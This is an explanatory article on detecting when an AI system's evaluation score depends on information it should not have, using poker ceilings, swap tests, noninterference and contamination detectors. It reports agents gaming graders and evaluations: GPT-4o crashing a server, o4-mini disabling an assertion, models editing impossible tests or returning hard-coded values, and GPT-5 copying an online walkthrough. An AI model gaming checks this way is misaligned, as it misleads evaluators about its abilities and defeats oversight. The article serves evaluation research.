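# Detecting when an AI system's performance depends on information it should not have

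## What counts as information an AI system should not have?

Evaluators give an AI system a set of tasks, score the results and treat the score as a measure of ability. The score is a good measure only if the system earned it using the information the evaluators meant it to have. For example, two software agents (programs in which a language model runs commands and edits files) might receive the same bug report from an open-source library. One agent reproduces the error, traces it to a faulty line and rewrites the line. The other downloads a later version of the library and copies the maintainers' fix. Both patches work, so the agents get equal scores, but only the first agent's score predicts performance on new bugs, which have no fix to copy yet.

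Permitted information is everything the evaluator intends the system to have when it acts. In the example, this includes the bug report, the code as it stood on the day of the report, and general knowledge such as how the programming language works. A privileged channel is any route by which other information reaches the system and can affect its output. In the example, the download is the privileged channel. Neither term implies bad conduct. An agent may use a privileged channel because nobody told it not to, and its score is then just as misleading as if it had broken a rule.

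### Hidden cards and information sets

Card games allow an exact version of these definitions. The full state of a poker game includes every player's cards, but each player sees only their own cards and the public actions. An information set is all the states that a player cannot tell apart given what they have seen. Schmid (2021) illustrates the idea with Kuhn poker in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, a doctoral thesis on game-playing programs. Kuhn poker is a toy game in which each player gets one card from a three-card deck of jack, queen and king. If the first player holds the queen and bets, and the second holds the jack, the full state consists of the bet, the queen and the jack. The first player sees the bet and the queen, and the second sees the bet and the jack.

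A strategy, in Schmid's definition, maps each information set to a probability distribution over the actions available there. It follows that a legitimate strategy is a function of the information set only. Write I for the information set, h for the true state inside it, and π(a | I) for the probability that the strategy assigns to action a. Then a player without a privileged channel satisfies

P(a | h) = π(a | I) for every state h in I.

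The hidden card can change what the player wins or loses, but not how likely the player is to take a given action.

A poker player holds the queen and faces a bet from an opponent who either has the king or is bluffing with the jack. The player can't see the opponent's card, so they may call always, never, or one time in three, but they must call at the same rate against the jack as against the king. A player who calls every bluff and folds to every king over many hands is getting information from somewhere else. A single hand shows very little, since a player who calls at random one time in three will fold correctly to a king two times in three.

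The same condition holds in games of realistic size. Schmid gives about 6 × 10^164 histories (sequences of deals and actions) and about 6 × 10^161 information states for a competition version of no-limit Texas hold'em. On average, a player has to treat around a thousand situations alike because the player cannot tell them apart.

The formalism that Schmid favours also gives players perfect recall, so an information state contains all of a player's observations and past actions, in order. The rough counterpart for a language-model agent is its instructions, its tool outputs, its own earlier steps, and whatever it learned in training. An evaluator can log the first three, but nobody can fully list what a large model learned in training, so a question that has an exact answer in poker often has only a probable one for language models.

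### The rule from data mining

Data mining, which fits predictive models to large collections of records, has a rule for cases where no game tree exists. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the prediction target that should not legitimately be available to the modeller. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) specifies that the information would not legitimately be available when the prediction is made. A feature, or input variable, is therefore legitimate only if the model would have it when it makes the prediction.

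Kaufman and colleagues cite a controversy over the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, a public contest to predict links in an anonymised social network. The winning team worked out who many of the users were, so it could look up links that other entrants had to predict.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a study that predicted hypertension using features that included the use of anti-hypertensive drugs. The model would not have that information for a new patient who has not been diagnosed. And if a doctor already knows that the patient takes the drugs, predicting hypertension is trivial. The timing rule is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a feature can be available in time and still make the prediction trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that legitimacy depends on the problem and takes domain knowledge to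 judge, and they decline to divide illegitimate features into sub-types. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, notes that the more features a model has, the more likely it is to include an illegitimate one and the harder it is to scrutinise each.

These errors are common, and they have changed scientific conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields, and they regard that count as a lower bound. They then re-examined civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every such paper in their review failed to reproduce because of leakage that could not be detected by reading the paper alone. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

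A leak can also have almost no effect on performance. Sharma ran 600 paired comparisons between a clean and a leaky version of the same analysis, and measured the difference in ROC-AUC, a score for how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. Copying a fifth of the test cases, including their labels, into the training data raised the score by 1.52 percentage points on average. Using the test cases' input values, without their labels, to scale the features had an average effect of about zero.

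Copied cases raised scores by 2.55 points for random forests, which can isolate very specific cases, but by only 0.65 for logistic regression. Small effects were partly due to some of the datasets being so easy that clean scores were already near the maximum. The experiment covers small tabular problems, so its numbers do not transfer to language models, but the distinction between finding a privileged channel and showing that it produced the score still applies. Sharma recommends auditing by pathway, which means asking what held-out information can influence the model and how directly.

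### Routes into an AI system

For today's AI systems, the pathways fall into four groups.

- Test material in training data. A developer collects text from the web, a public exam and its answer key are in the collection, and the model learns the key.
- Answers found during the test. OpenAI's GPT-5, attempting a hacking challenge, downloaded an online walkthrough and submitted the secret string printed there.
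- Hidden state or answers exposed by the environment or the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and records what it does. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, discovered that agents had found a solution string in a configuration file left within their reach.
- Hidden information used as a teacher in training. A developer trains a poker program to imitate a teacher program that sees all the cards, then removes the teacher before play.

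Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or hidden grading rules in a model's training data. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds the test's questions or answers while taking the test. Writing a benchmark after a model's release keeps it out of that model's training data, but CAISI points out that the agent may still find solutions during the evaluation. CAISI's term "solution contamination" covers answers found online or in the test environment, but not those in training data.

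The teacher route differs from the others in the list because the finished program sees only its own cards during play. Its strategy can therefore be a proper function of the information set, even though hidden cards shaped it during training. Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the evaluator wanted to know.

### Leaked solutions and gamed graders

An agent can also get an undeserved score without any information it should not have. In an overview that CAISI published in November 2025, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They divide it into solution contamination, where the model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where the model exploits a weakness in the automated scoring to get a high score without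 doing the intended task.

CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, has a clear example of grader gaming. Each task requires the agent to exploit a known vulnerability in a server, and the scoring system checks for an effect such as the server becoming unresponsive. In one case CAISI describes, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to craft a request that would send the server into an infinite loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server went down, and the scoring system recorded a success. GPT-4o did this without any secret information about the vulnerability.

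Coding tests have the same weakness. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real past bugs in open-source software, overlapping keys and values caused an assertion (a built-in check that halts the program when something is wrong) to fail. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion instead. CAISI found that this model had passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would clearly fail as real repairs.

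Better graders reduce gaming but do little about leaks, so the two problems need different checks. A gamed solution is usually defective, and an engineer who reads o4-mini's patch can see that the bug is still there. But a leaked solution may have no flaws to find. The copied fix in the opening example is the maintainers' own, and testing it can't show whether the model copied it or diagnosed the bug itself, so the evaluator has to find out where it came from.

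Gaming was the larger problem in CAISI's data. Hamin and Edelman report that models succeeded through denial-of-service attacks like GPT-4o's in at least 4.8% of CVE-Bench logs, while no other kind of cheating in their table exceeded 0.3% on its benchmark. The CVE-Bench figure comes from only 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in a few of them, so it reflects how the benchmark was built as much as how the models behaved.

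Some cases involve both contamination and gaming. If an agent finds the hidden tests in its environment and writes code that returns exactly the values they require, it has used a privileged channel to game the grader. This is why the definition of contamination includes hidden grading rules. If the agent worked out the same trick from tests it was allowed to see, it still gamed the grader, but with permitted information.

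### The claim decides what is permitted

Whether a model should have web search during a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model answers a medical question by finding the right page. If the evaluator wants to claim that the model can research medical questions, the search is part of the skill being tested, but if the claim is that the model knows medicine unaided, the same search makes the measurement invalid.

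The same principle applies in scientific work. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a study in histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, whose training and test data both included observations of the same patients. They count this as leakage because the study's claim concerned new patients. However, they accept dependence between training and test data when the claim is about data with that same dependence. For example, a hospital that wants to monitor patients it already has on file could legitimately use such a test.

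For agents, CAISI defines a leak as access to information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what the realistic setting would offer. These two criteria usually agree, but they can conflict. Real security researchers search the web, so an agent that looks up a published walkthrough is behaving much as they would. The walkthrough is still a leak if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can break into a system that nobody has written about. When the criteria conflict, the decision should follow the claim that the score is meant to support, because readers of the score will rely on that claim.

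General knowledge is harder to classify. The data-mining rule suggests asking whether the system would have equivalent knowledge in the next case that the claim covers. A textbook chapter on a common type of bug is permitted because it will also help with the next bug, while the maintainers' fix for this particular bug is not permitted because it won't. A blog post about a nearly identical bug in a related library is less clear. It is permitted if new bugs usually come with posts of that sort, which depends on facts about software rather than about AI.

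Evaluators should decide what information a system may use before they test it, if only because they may be tempted to change the rules once they see the scores. Hamin and Edelman recommend putting clear rules in the task prompt and setting a common standard for what agents may use on each benchmark. Without a common standard, two laboratories can run the same benchmark, one with internet access and one without, and publish scores that measure different abilities under the same name.

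### Kinds of evidence

Once the permitted information is defined, an evaluator can look for evidence that a score depended on anything else. Sometimes the evaluator can calculate a performance ceiling, the best expected score any system could reach using only the permitted information, and compare the actual score with it. In a swap test, the evaluator changes only the hidden facts and checks whether behaviour changes. In a card game, records of play may show decisions that follow hidden cards, provided there are enough hands to give the analysis power (the probability of detecting a leak of a given size when one exists). Trace detectors infer contamination from signs of memory in a model's outputs or probabilities. An evaluator can also alter the test and see how far the score falls, or read the transcript, which records an agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls during a test. The model's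 reasoning and internal activity may also help show where an answer came from.

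## How well could any system do without the hidden information?

Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, because nothing they know helps predict how it will land. Someone who calls 70% of several thousand tosses correctly must be getting information about the tosses in advance. The same reasoning works for any task where an evaluator can calculate the best average performance possible without the hidden information. In a card game, this ceiling is the highest average result of any strategy that uses only what the player is allowed to observe.

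A long-run average above the ceiling proves that extra information reached the system. This is the strongest conclusion that scores alone can support, because the ceiling applies to every possible system, so exceptional skill cannot explain the result. A system that scores below the ceiling may still have hidden information but use it rarely or badly.

### The ceiling in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work out the ceiling by hand. Each player puts one chip (the ante) into the pot before the deal, and the card that neither player gets stays face down. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (passes without betting). If the first player checks, the second player can check or bet. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. A player therefore wins or loses one chip per hand, or two if someone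 calls a bet.

The best possible result without the hidden information depends on the opponent. Here the opponent is a second player who follows an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection* (Metzner and Zwillinger, 2020) describes this player's strategy. With the king, the second player bets after a check and calls any bet. With the queen, they check after a check and call a bet one time in three. With the jack, they fold to any bet, but after a check they bluff one time in three.

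The first player has three sensible plans for each hand. The table gives the average result in chips for each plan and deal.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Bet | Check, then fold to a bet | Check, then call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | +4/3 | +1 | +1 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +1/3 | +4/3 |
| Queen | King | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +1/3 | +4/3 |
| Jack | King | −2 | −1 | −2 |
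| Jack | Queen | 0 | −1 | −1 |

For example, when the first player bets with a king and the opponent holds a queen, the opponent calls one time in three and loses two chips, and otherwise folds and loses one. The opponent's average loss is (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 1) = 4/3 chips.

An honest first player must use the same plan, or the same random mixture of plans, in both rows for a given card. The best plan's average over the two rows is 7/6 with the king, −1/3 with the queen and −1 with the jack. The three cards are equally likely, so the ceiling is (7/6 − 1/3 − 1) / 3 = −1/18 chips per hand. Mixing plans can't raise this, because a mixture never averages more than its best plan.

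A player who sees the opponent's card can choose the best plan in every row. The six results are 4/3, 4/3, −1, 4/3, −1 and 0, which average +1/3. Peeking adds 7/18 of a chip per hand to the player's average result. The player still loses a chip whenever the opponent has the king.

Metzner and Zwillinger analyse the same kind of cheating, in which a player looks at the face-down card and so knows what the opponent holds. Their hand-calculated values for play against an unsuspecting opponent contain two arithmetic errors. When the first player peeks, they give that player 7/18, but the correct value is 6/18 because they count only half the loss from called bluffs with the jack. When the second player peeks, they give the first player −12/18, but the correct value is −4/18 because they leave out the hands that the first player wins. The corrections reverse their conclusion that the second player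 gains more by peeking at an unsuspecting opponent. The first player gains 7/18 by peeking, and the second player gains only 3/18.

### How many hands the test needs

The ceiling limits the long-run average, and an honest player can beat it for a while by luck. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest player and wants an 80% chance of catching a cheat. The number of hands needed is roughly

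n = ((1.645 σ₀ + 0.842 σ₁) / δ)²

where δ is the cheat's average excess over the ceiling, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single hand for the honest player and the cheat. For an honest first player who plays the equilibrium without bluffing, σ₀ is about 1.18 chips. For a constant peeker, σ₁ is about 1.25 and δ is 7/18, so about 59 hands are enough. Over 59 hands, the honest player expects to lose about three chips and the peeker expects to win about 20. The evaluator would raise the alarm at a profit of 12 or more.

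A player who peeks on a tenth of hands has a tenth of the excess. The number of hands needed to detect the peeking grows with the inverse square of the excess, so the evaluator needs about 5,700. This player still loses an average of 1/60 of a chip per hand, so an evaluator who investigates only winners would miss them.

### Each opponent has a different ceiling

The ceiling of −1/18 applies only against the equilibrium opponent. Against someone who folds to every bet, an honest first player can bet every time and win one chip per hand, three times what the peeker earns from the equilibrium opponent.

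The best score possible without peeking also depends on whether the opponent suspects cheating. Metzner and Zwillinger used game-solving software and found that when the honest player knows about the peeking and adapts, the first player averages 1/9 if they are the one peeking and −1/9 if the second player is. The second player can hold a peeker to 1/9 by calling two-thirds of bets with the queen and never bluffing with the jack. But an honest first player can also average 1/9 against this defence, by betting every king and otherwise checking and folding. Peeking then gains nothing over the best honest play, so it can't be detected from the results.

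### A ceiling for a real game

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe Cepheus, a nearly perfect strategy they first announced in 2015. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, and computing the strategy took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where the big blind is the unit of stakes. With perfect play on both sides, the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. This advantage cancels out when the players alternate as dealer, and Schmid points out that an optimal player who plays both positions cannot lose on average. Cepheus is not quite optimal, but an opponent without the hidden information can win at most 0.986 mbb/g from it on average, a figure known as its exploitability.

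Professional players commonly hope to win about 50 mbb/g from weaker opponents. Anyone who kept up that rate against Cepheus would have to be using hidden information, such as Cepheus's cards. Detecting this takes many hands because luck gives the result of a single hand a standard deviation of about five big blinds, or 5,000 mbb. With the same 5% and 80% standards, an evaluator would need about 64,000 hands to detect someone who wins 50 mbb/g, and about 1.9 million for someone who wins 10. Adjusting the results for lucky cards can reduce these numbers.

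The argument fails against weaker opponents. Hyperborean 2009, an earlier poker program, lost 18.9 mbb/g to Cepheus, but its exploitability was about 441 mbb/g. A player designed to exploit its weaknesses could therefore win more than 20 times as much from it as Cepheus did, without seeing its cards. Bowling and colleagues let website visitors play Cepheus and sorted those who played at least 500 games into five skill tiers. Cepheus won 87 mbb/g from the top tier and 225 mbb/g from the bottom tier, without seeing anyone's cards or adapting to their mistakes.

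An opponent's exploitability is the ceiling on what a fair player can expect to win against them, but evaluators can calculate it only if they know the opponent's full strategy. Nobody knows a human player's full strategy, so a huge winning rate against people does not by itself prove cheating. The guarantee also holds only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Schmid notes that equilibrium strategies lose it with more than two players, so a six-player table has no comparable ceiling.

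### Benchmarks with a random answer key

Evaluators can also design a test to limit the score a system can expect without the hidden information. In 2025, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane proposed benchmarks whose questions have several equally valid answers, only one of which, chosen at random, is marked correct in the answer key. For example, a question might ask for a prime number between 12 and 18 and offer 13 and 17 as options. If every question has two such options, no model's expected score can exceed 50% without information about the key.

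The false-alarm rate is exact because the draws are independent of the model. A model without the key has an even chance on each question, even if it prefers the first option or the smaller number. Its probability of getting 120 or more out of 200 is about 0.003. A model that has memorised a fifth of the key and guesses the rest would average 60%, and about 150 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. If it had memorised only 2%, it would average 51%, and the same chance of detection would take about 15,500 questions.

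In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) include a similar random draw in a small part of a benchmark. They add questions that contain a trigger phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and label all questions that share a phrase with the same randomly chosen option. A model trained on the test learns to give that option when the phrase appears. A model not trained on it also has a most frequent answer for each phrase, and with ten options this has a one in ten chance of matching the random label. For such a model, the number of matches therefore follows a binomial distribution, in which each phrase counts as one draw however many questions contain it.

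To simulate contamination, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on the doctored tests for one pass. With eight phrases and ten options, every contaminated model matched at least seven of the eight labels, and no clean model matched more than one. The probability that a clean model would match seven or more by chance is about seven in ten million. With only one phrase, two of the five clean models matched by chance, so the method needs several phrases to be useful.

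These experiments gave the models concentrated exposure to the test, so they show less about a model whose huge training set included the test only once. The phrases also have to be in the benchmark before its release, and a developer who recognises them can delete the questions that contain them. A match proves that the model trained on the test, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score on the ordinary questions came from that training.

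### Wrong keys and known distributions

Many older benchmarks contain a similar trap by accident, because their answer keys have mistakes. On those questions, a model that memorised the key will score higher than one that works out the right answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions where stronger models were less likely to agree with the key. One reward model (a model that rates other models' answers, often during training) agreed with the suspected errors 78% of the time, against 38% for other reward models.

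This is weaker evidence than beating a random key, because mistakes in a key are not random and a model can share the bias that caused them. Land and Bikel conclude that either contamination or over-optimisation for this kind of benchmark could explain the result, and that the responses alone are not enough to tell which.

A related check is to correct the benchmark's answer key and score the models again. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of tests that ask which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, corrected 211 of 363 suspect labels in a public benchmark. Models that had memorised the old labels should be less accurate on those questions after the correction. The study treats the check as evidence rather than proof, because it tests for memory of the published labels but not of the correct usage.

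Researchers can also calculate an exact ceiling on performance when they generate the tasks from a known probability distribution. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this for tasks in which a model learns from examples. The lowest average prediction error that any predictor could achieve without knowing the answers falls from 3.99 bits with no examples to about 0.01 bits with eight. A leak would be easy to see with no examples, because a model that knew the answers could beat the limit by almost four bits, but hard to see after eight, when it could beat the limit by only about 0.01 bits.

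### How much information got in?

The excess gives a lower limit on how much information reached the system. The calculation comes from quantitative information flow, the part of computer security that measures how much a system reveals about its secrets. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a leaky system as a channel, a table of the probabilities C(x, y) that the secret x produces the observation y. Some of the same researchers published the following bound in 2012.

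Let p(x) be the probability of each secret given the permitted information, and let g(a, x) be the score for answer a when the secret is x. Scores must not be negative. The ceiling V is the highest value of Σₓ p(x) g(a, x) over all answers a. A system that sees y can choose a different answer for each observation, so its expected score S satisfies

S ≤ Σ_y max_a Σₓ p(x) C(x, y) g(a, x) ≤ V × Σ_y maxₓ C(x, y).

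The second step replaces each C(x, y) with the largest value for that observation, which can only raise the total. The base-2 logarithm of the last sum is a measure of the channel's capacity in bits, known as min-capacity. Therefore

capacity ≥ log₂(S / V).

A long-run score of 60% on a test with a 50% ceiling implies at least log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26, bits of hidden information per question. An observed score of 120 out of 200 implies only about 0.1 bits, because the true score could be as low as 54% after allowing for luck at the 5% level.

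The bound can rule out a suspected leak that is too small to explain the score. If the leak could only have revealed which half of a ten-option list contained the answer, it gave the model one bit of information, which could at most double its score from 10% to 20%.

Kuhn poker needs an adjustment because its results can be negative. Adding two chips to every hand raises the ceiling from −1/18 to 35/18 and the peeker's average from 1/3 to 42/18. The ratio is again 1.2, so the peeker must receive at least 0.26 bits per hand. It actually receives a full bit by learning which of two cards the opponent holds, so a cheat may receive far more information than the bound calculated from its score.

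### Tests that an honest system cannot pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed coding tasks that no agent can pass honestly. They took programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the expected output. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a value that contradicts the written specification. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results from the same input. The agent is instructed to stop and report flawed tests instead of working around them, so any agent that passes has disobeyed its instructions.

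Leading models often passed the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test input and returned the expected value. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that compares as equal to any text, so contradictory checks both succeeded.

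The agents were allowed to read the tests, so these passes show grader gaming rather than a leak. The highest possible score is zero only for an agent that follows the instructions.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a version with hidden tests. This version is closer to a leak detector, because an agent can't deliberately match an altered value it hasn't seen. Success fell to nearly zero, and most of the remaining passes came from code that tried to accommodate unexpected tests. Frequent passes in this version would suggest the agent had found the hidden tests.

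The pass rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, replacing a loose prompt with the strictest one reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving it an explicit way to stop and ask for human help reduced its rate from 54% to 9%.

The honest rate is zero only if the altered tests really are impossible. Zhong and colleagues discarded SWE-bench tasks whose altered tests passed with either the original fix or an empty change, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those have no standard solutions. The conflicting tasks are safer evidence, since the single altered value in a one-off task might fit another reasonable reading of a vague specification.

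In *Truthgate*, a follow-up from November 2026, Ghosh ran newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the passes were on one-off tasks. Ghosh's prompt and tools differ from the main 2025 set-up, so the rates do not show a trend, but current models from the same developer still differ widely.

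Unlike a pass on a truly impossible task, a pass on an ordinary coding task does not prove that an agent cheated, because an honest agent can pass too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) therefore looked for cheating on LiveCodeBench problems using extra hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge worked well on clear cases, and the extra tests added little. But a judge can miss cheating or flag honest work.

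### When the ceiling is unknown

Most AI tests have no useful ceiling on what a system can score using only permitted information. A sufficiently capable system could solve every problem in a mathematics exam or fix every bug in a coding benchmark. The ceiling is therefore 100%, apart from any errors in the answer key, and no score can exceed it.

The best result so far does not show how well a system could do without the hidden information. *ZeroBench* is a set of 100 difficult questions about images. At its release, all 20 systems tested failed every question on the first attempt. Tests of 26 newer systems over the following year showed clear progress, although the best still solved only a minority of the questions. An evaluator who had treated zero as the ceiling would have mistaken any real improvement for a leak. The score would be the same whether a newer system solved a question because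 it counts objects more accurately or because it had seen the answer.

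## Does the system act differently when only the hidden facts change?

Suppose a poker program holds a pair of nines and faces a bet. In a swap test, an evaluator runs this decision many times, giving the opponent aces in half the runs and a worthless hand in the other half, while the program sees exactly the same cards and bets. If the program calls more often against the worthless hand, information about the opponent's cards is reaching it.

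The test checks whether the system gives each action the same probability in every hidden state within an information set, as honest play requires. The evaluator doesn't need to know the performance ceiling, so the test also works on tasks without a useful ceiling and on systems that cheat but still lose.

### Noninterference

In computer security, the same condition is called noninterference. Researchers at the research institute SRI developed the theory, and Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published the definition in 1982. *Noninterference*, a Purdue University lecture on their paper, explains it with two groups of users who share a computer. The first group does not interfere with the second if deleting all of the first group's commands would not change what the second group sees.

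Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2007), in *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language*, use a version of non-interference that changes the secret values instead of deleting commands. They divide a program's variables into high (confidential) and low (public). The program is non-interfering if any two starting states with the same low values end with the same low values, whatever their high values. In a card game, the opponent's cards are the high input, the player's own observations are the low input, and the player's action is the low output.

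Information theory gives the condition a numerical form. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, in bits. For the action A and the hidden state H, given the information set I, it is

MI(A; H | I) = Σ P(a, h) log₂ [P(a | h) / P(a | I)],

where the sum covers every action a and state h, and I is the information set that contains h. If each action is equally likely throughout an information set, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the total is zero. Any dependence on the hidden state makes the total positive. Clark and colleagues proved that noninterference and zero conditional mutual information are equivalent for programs without randomness, provided every combination of inputs can occur. The formula also covers players who randomise.

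The comparison has to stay within one information set, because mixing sets can create a false leak or hide a real one. A Kuhn poker player who bets only with the king never bets when the opponent has the king, since the deck contains only one. Over all hands, the player's bets therefore correlate with the opponent's card, even though the player has not peeked. Clark and colleagues give an example of a hidden leak, in which a program outputs 1 when exactly one of two random bits, one secret and one public, is 1. The output alone has no correlation with the secret bit, but anyone who also knows the public bit can work out the secret one.

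Mutual information calculated from real data is almost never exactly zero, because chance produces small differences. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020), a study of leaks between programs on a shared processor, therefore uses simulation to estimate how large a value noise alone would produce. According to *F-BLEAU* (2019), the leakage-measuring tool leakiEst resamples the data to imitate a system with no leak, then checks whether the real measurement is far from those the imitation produces.

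### Running the test

A swap test has six steps.

1. Choose a decision and save everything the system has seen up to that point.
2. Prepare several hidden states that are consistent with what the system has seen.
3. Start each run with a fresh copy of the system that has no memory of other runs. Use the same settings and the same set of random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) for every hidden state.
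4. Run each hidden state many times, in random order, and include reruns in which nothing changes.
5. Compare how often the system takes each action in each hidden state.
6. Require stronger evidence if there are several decisions to test.

The best decisions to test are those where a player who knew the hidden state would act differently from one who didn't. *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024) describes such a position in a chess variant where players can inspect only a small part of the board each turn. Black's knight has moved to one of two squares and threatens White's king from either. White's best move is to capture the knight, but which piece can capture it depends on the square. A player who doesn't know where the knight is should move the king to safety. A cheating player would capture correctly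 in both cases, which would be noticeable after a few runs.

Cryptographers use a similar design to test whether a program's running time reveals its data. *FreeSBee* (2026) compares decryption times for one fixed input with times for random inputs, then repeats the comparison with other fixed inputs because some expose a leak faster than others. Evaluators should try several hidden states for the same reason.

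The number of runs the test needs depends on how much the system's behavior varies between identical runs. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, apply noninterference to tests of whether language-model agents resist attacks. They point out that it takes a pair of runs to show a violation. If identical reruns always give identical results, one changed action in a matched pair is enough to show it. They got identical results on reruns with seven open models on their own servers. But through a commercial interface, 13.8% of the results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash changed between identical runs.

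If a system's actions vary between identical runs, the evaluator has to compare how often it takes each action in each hidden state, because counting mismatched pairs of runs can miss a leak. Suppose a system bets 50% of the time in one hidden state and 60% in another. Two runs from different states disagree half the time, but so do two runs from the first state, so the mismatch rate doesn't reveal the leak. Comparing the betting rates over several hundred runs would reveal it.

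When the output is free text, such as a message in a negotiation, there may be no fixed list of actions to count. *Illusion* (2026), a study of systems made of several language models, converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning. It then compares how similar responses are within one condition and across two conditions. Small samples make the conditions look different even when they are identical, so the evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

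Testing 20 decisions at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average for a system that doesn't use the hidden facts. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of decisions, so each one needs a p-value below 0.25%.

### The peeking Kuhn player

In the Kuhn game above, a first player who holds the jack and peeks at the opponent's card should bet if it is a queen, because an opponent with a queen often folds, and check if it is a king, because an opponent with a king never folds. To test for this, the evaluator deals the player a jack eight times, four times against a queen and four times against a king. A player who always peeks will bet in all four queen hands and in none of the king hands.

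If the hidden card made no difference, the four bets would be equally likely to fall on any four of the eight hands. There are 70 ways to choose four hands from eight, and only one puts every bet against a queen, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 1.4%. This calculation, known as Fisher's exact test, does not require knowing how often an honest player bluffs. If the evaluator were testing 20 such decisions, they would need six hands against each card to correct for the number of tests. Betting on all six hands against a queen and on none of the others would give a p-value of 1/924.

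A player who peeks at the opponent's card a tenth of the time, and otherwise never bluffs with the jack, will bet the jack in 10% of hands against a queen and in none against a king. Five bets against the queen and none against the king are enough for significance at the 5% level. With about 65 hands against each card, the player has roughly an 80% chance of making at least five bets against the queen.

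The swap test needs eight hands to catch the constant peeker and 130 to catch the occasional one, compared with about 59 and 5,700 for the winnings test. Even if the evaluator had to wait for the jack to be dealt naturally, getting 130 jack hands would take only about 390 deals.

The swap test needs less data than the winnings test, mostly because it removes luck. In the winnings test, the deal and the opponent's random choices hide the small gain from peeking. The swap test controls the deal and records the player's choice before the opponent replies. It also uses only hands in which peeking would change that choice.

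The advantage is smaller if the player's honest strategy is random. Suppose the occasional peeker bluffs with the jack one time in three when not peeking. The player then bets 40% of the time against the queen and 30% against the king, and the evaluator needs about 300 hands against each card, which is still about a tenth of the number needed when using winnings.

The test can miss peeking if it examines the wrong decision. When the peeker holds the queen, its best first action is to check against either card, so that action doesn't reveal the peeking. Its play differs only after the opponent bets, when it calls against a jack and folds against a king.

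The swap test can also detect cheating that doesn't improve the system's results, as long as some choice still depends on the hidden card. For example, a system might peek at an opponent's card but gain nothing because the opponent has adapted to the peeking.

### Language models with private information

When a language model plays a card game, the harness has to describe the game state in text. *Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to convert numerical game states into readable descriptions before choosing an action. This step is worth checking in any such system, because a hidden card can end up in the prompt if the converter receives the whole state instead of one player's view.

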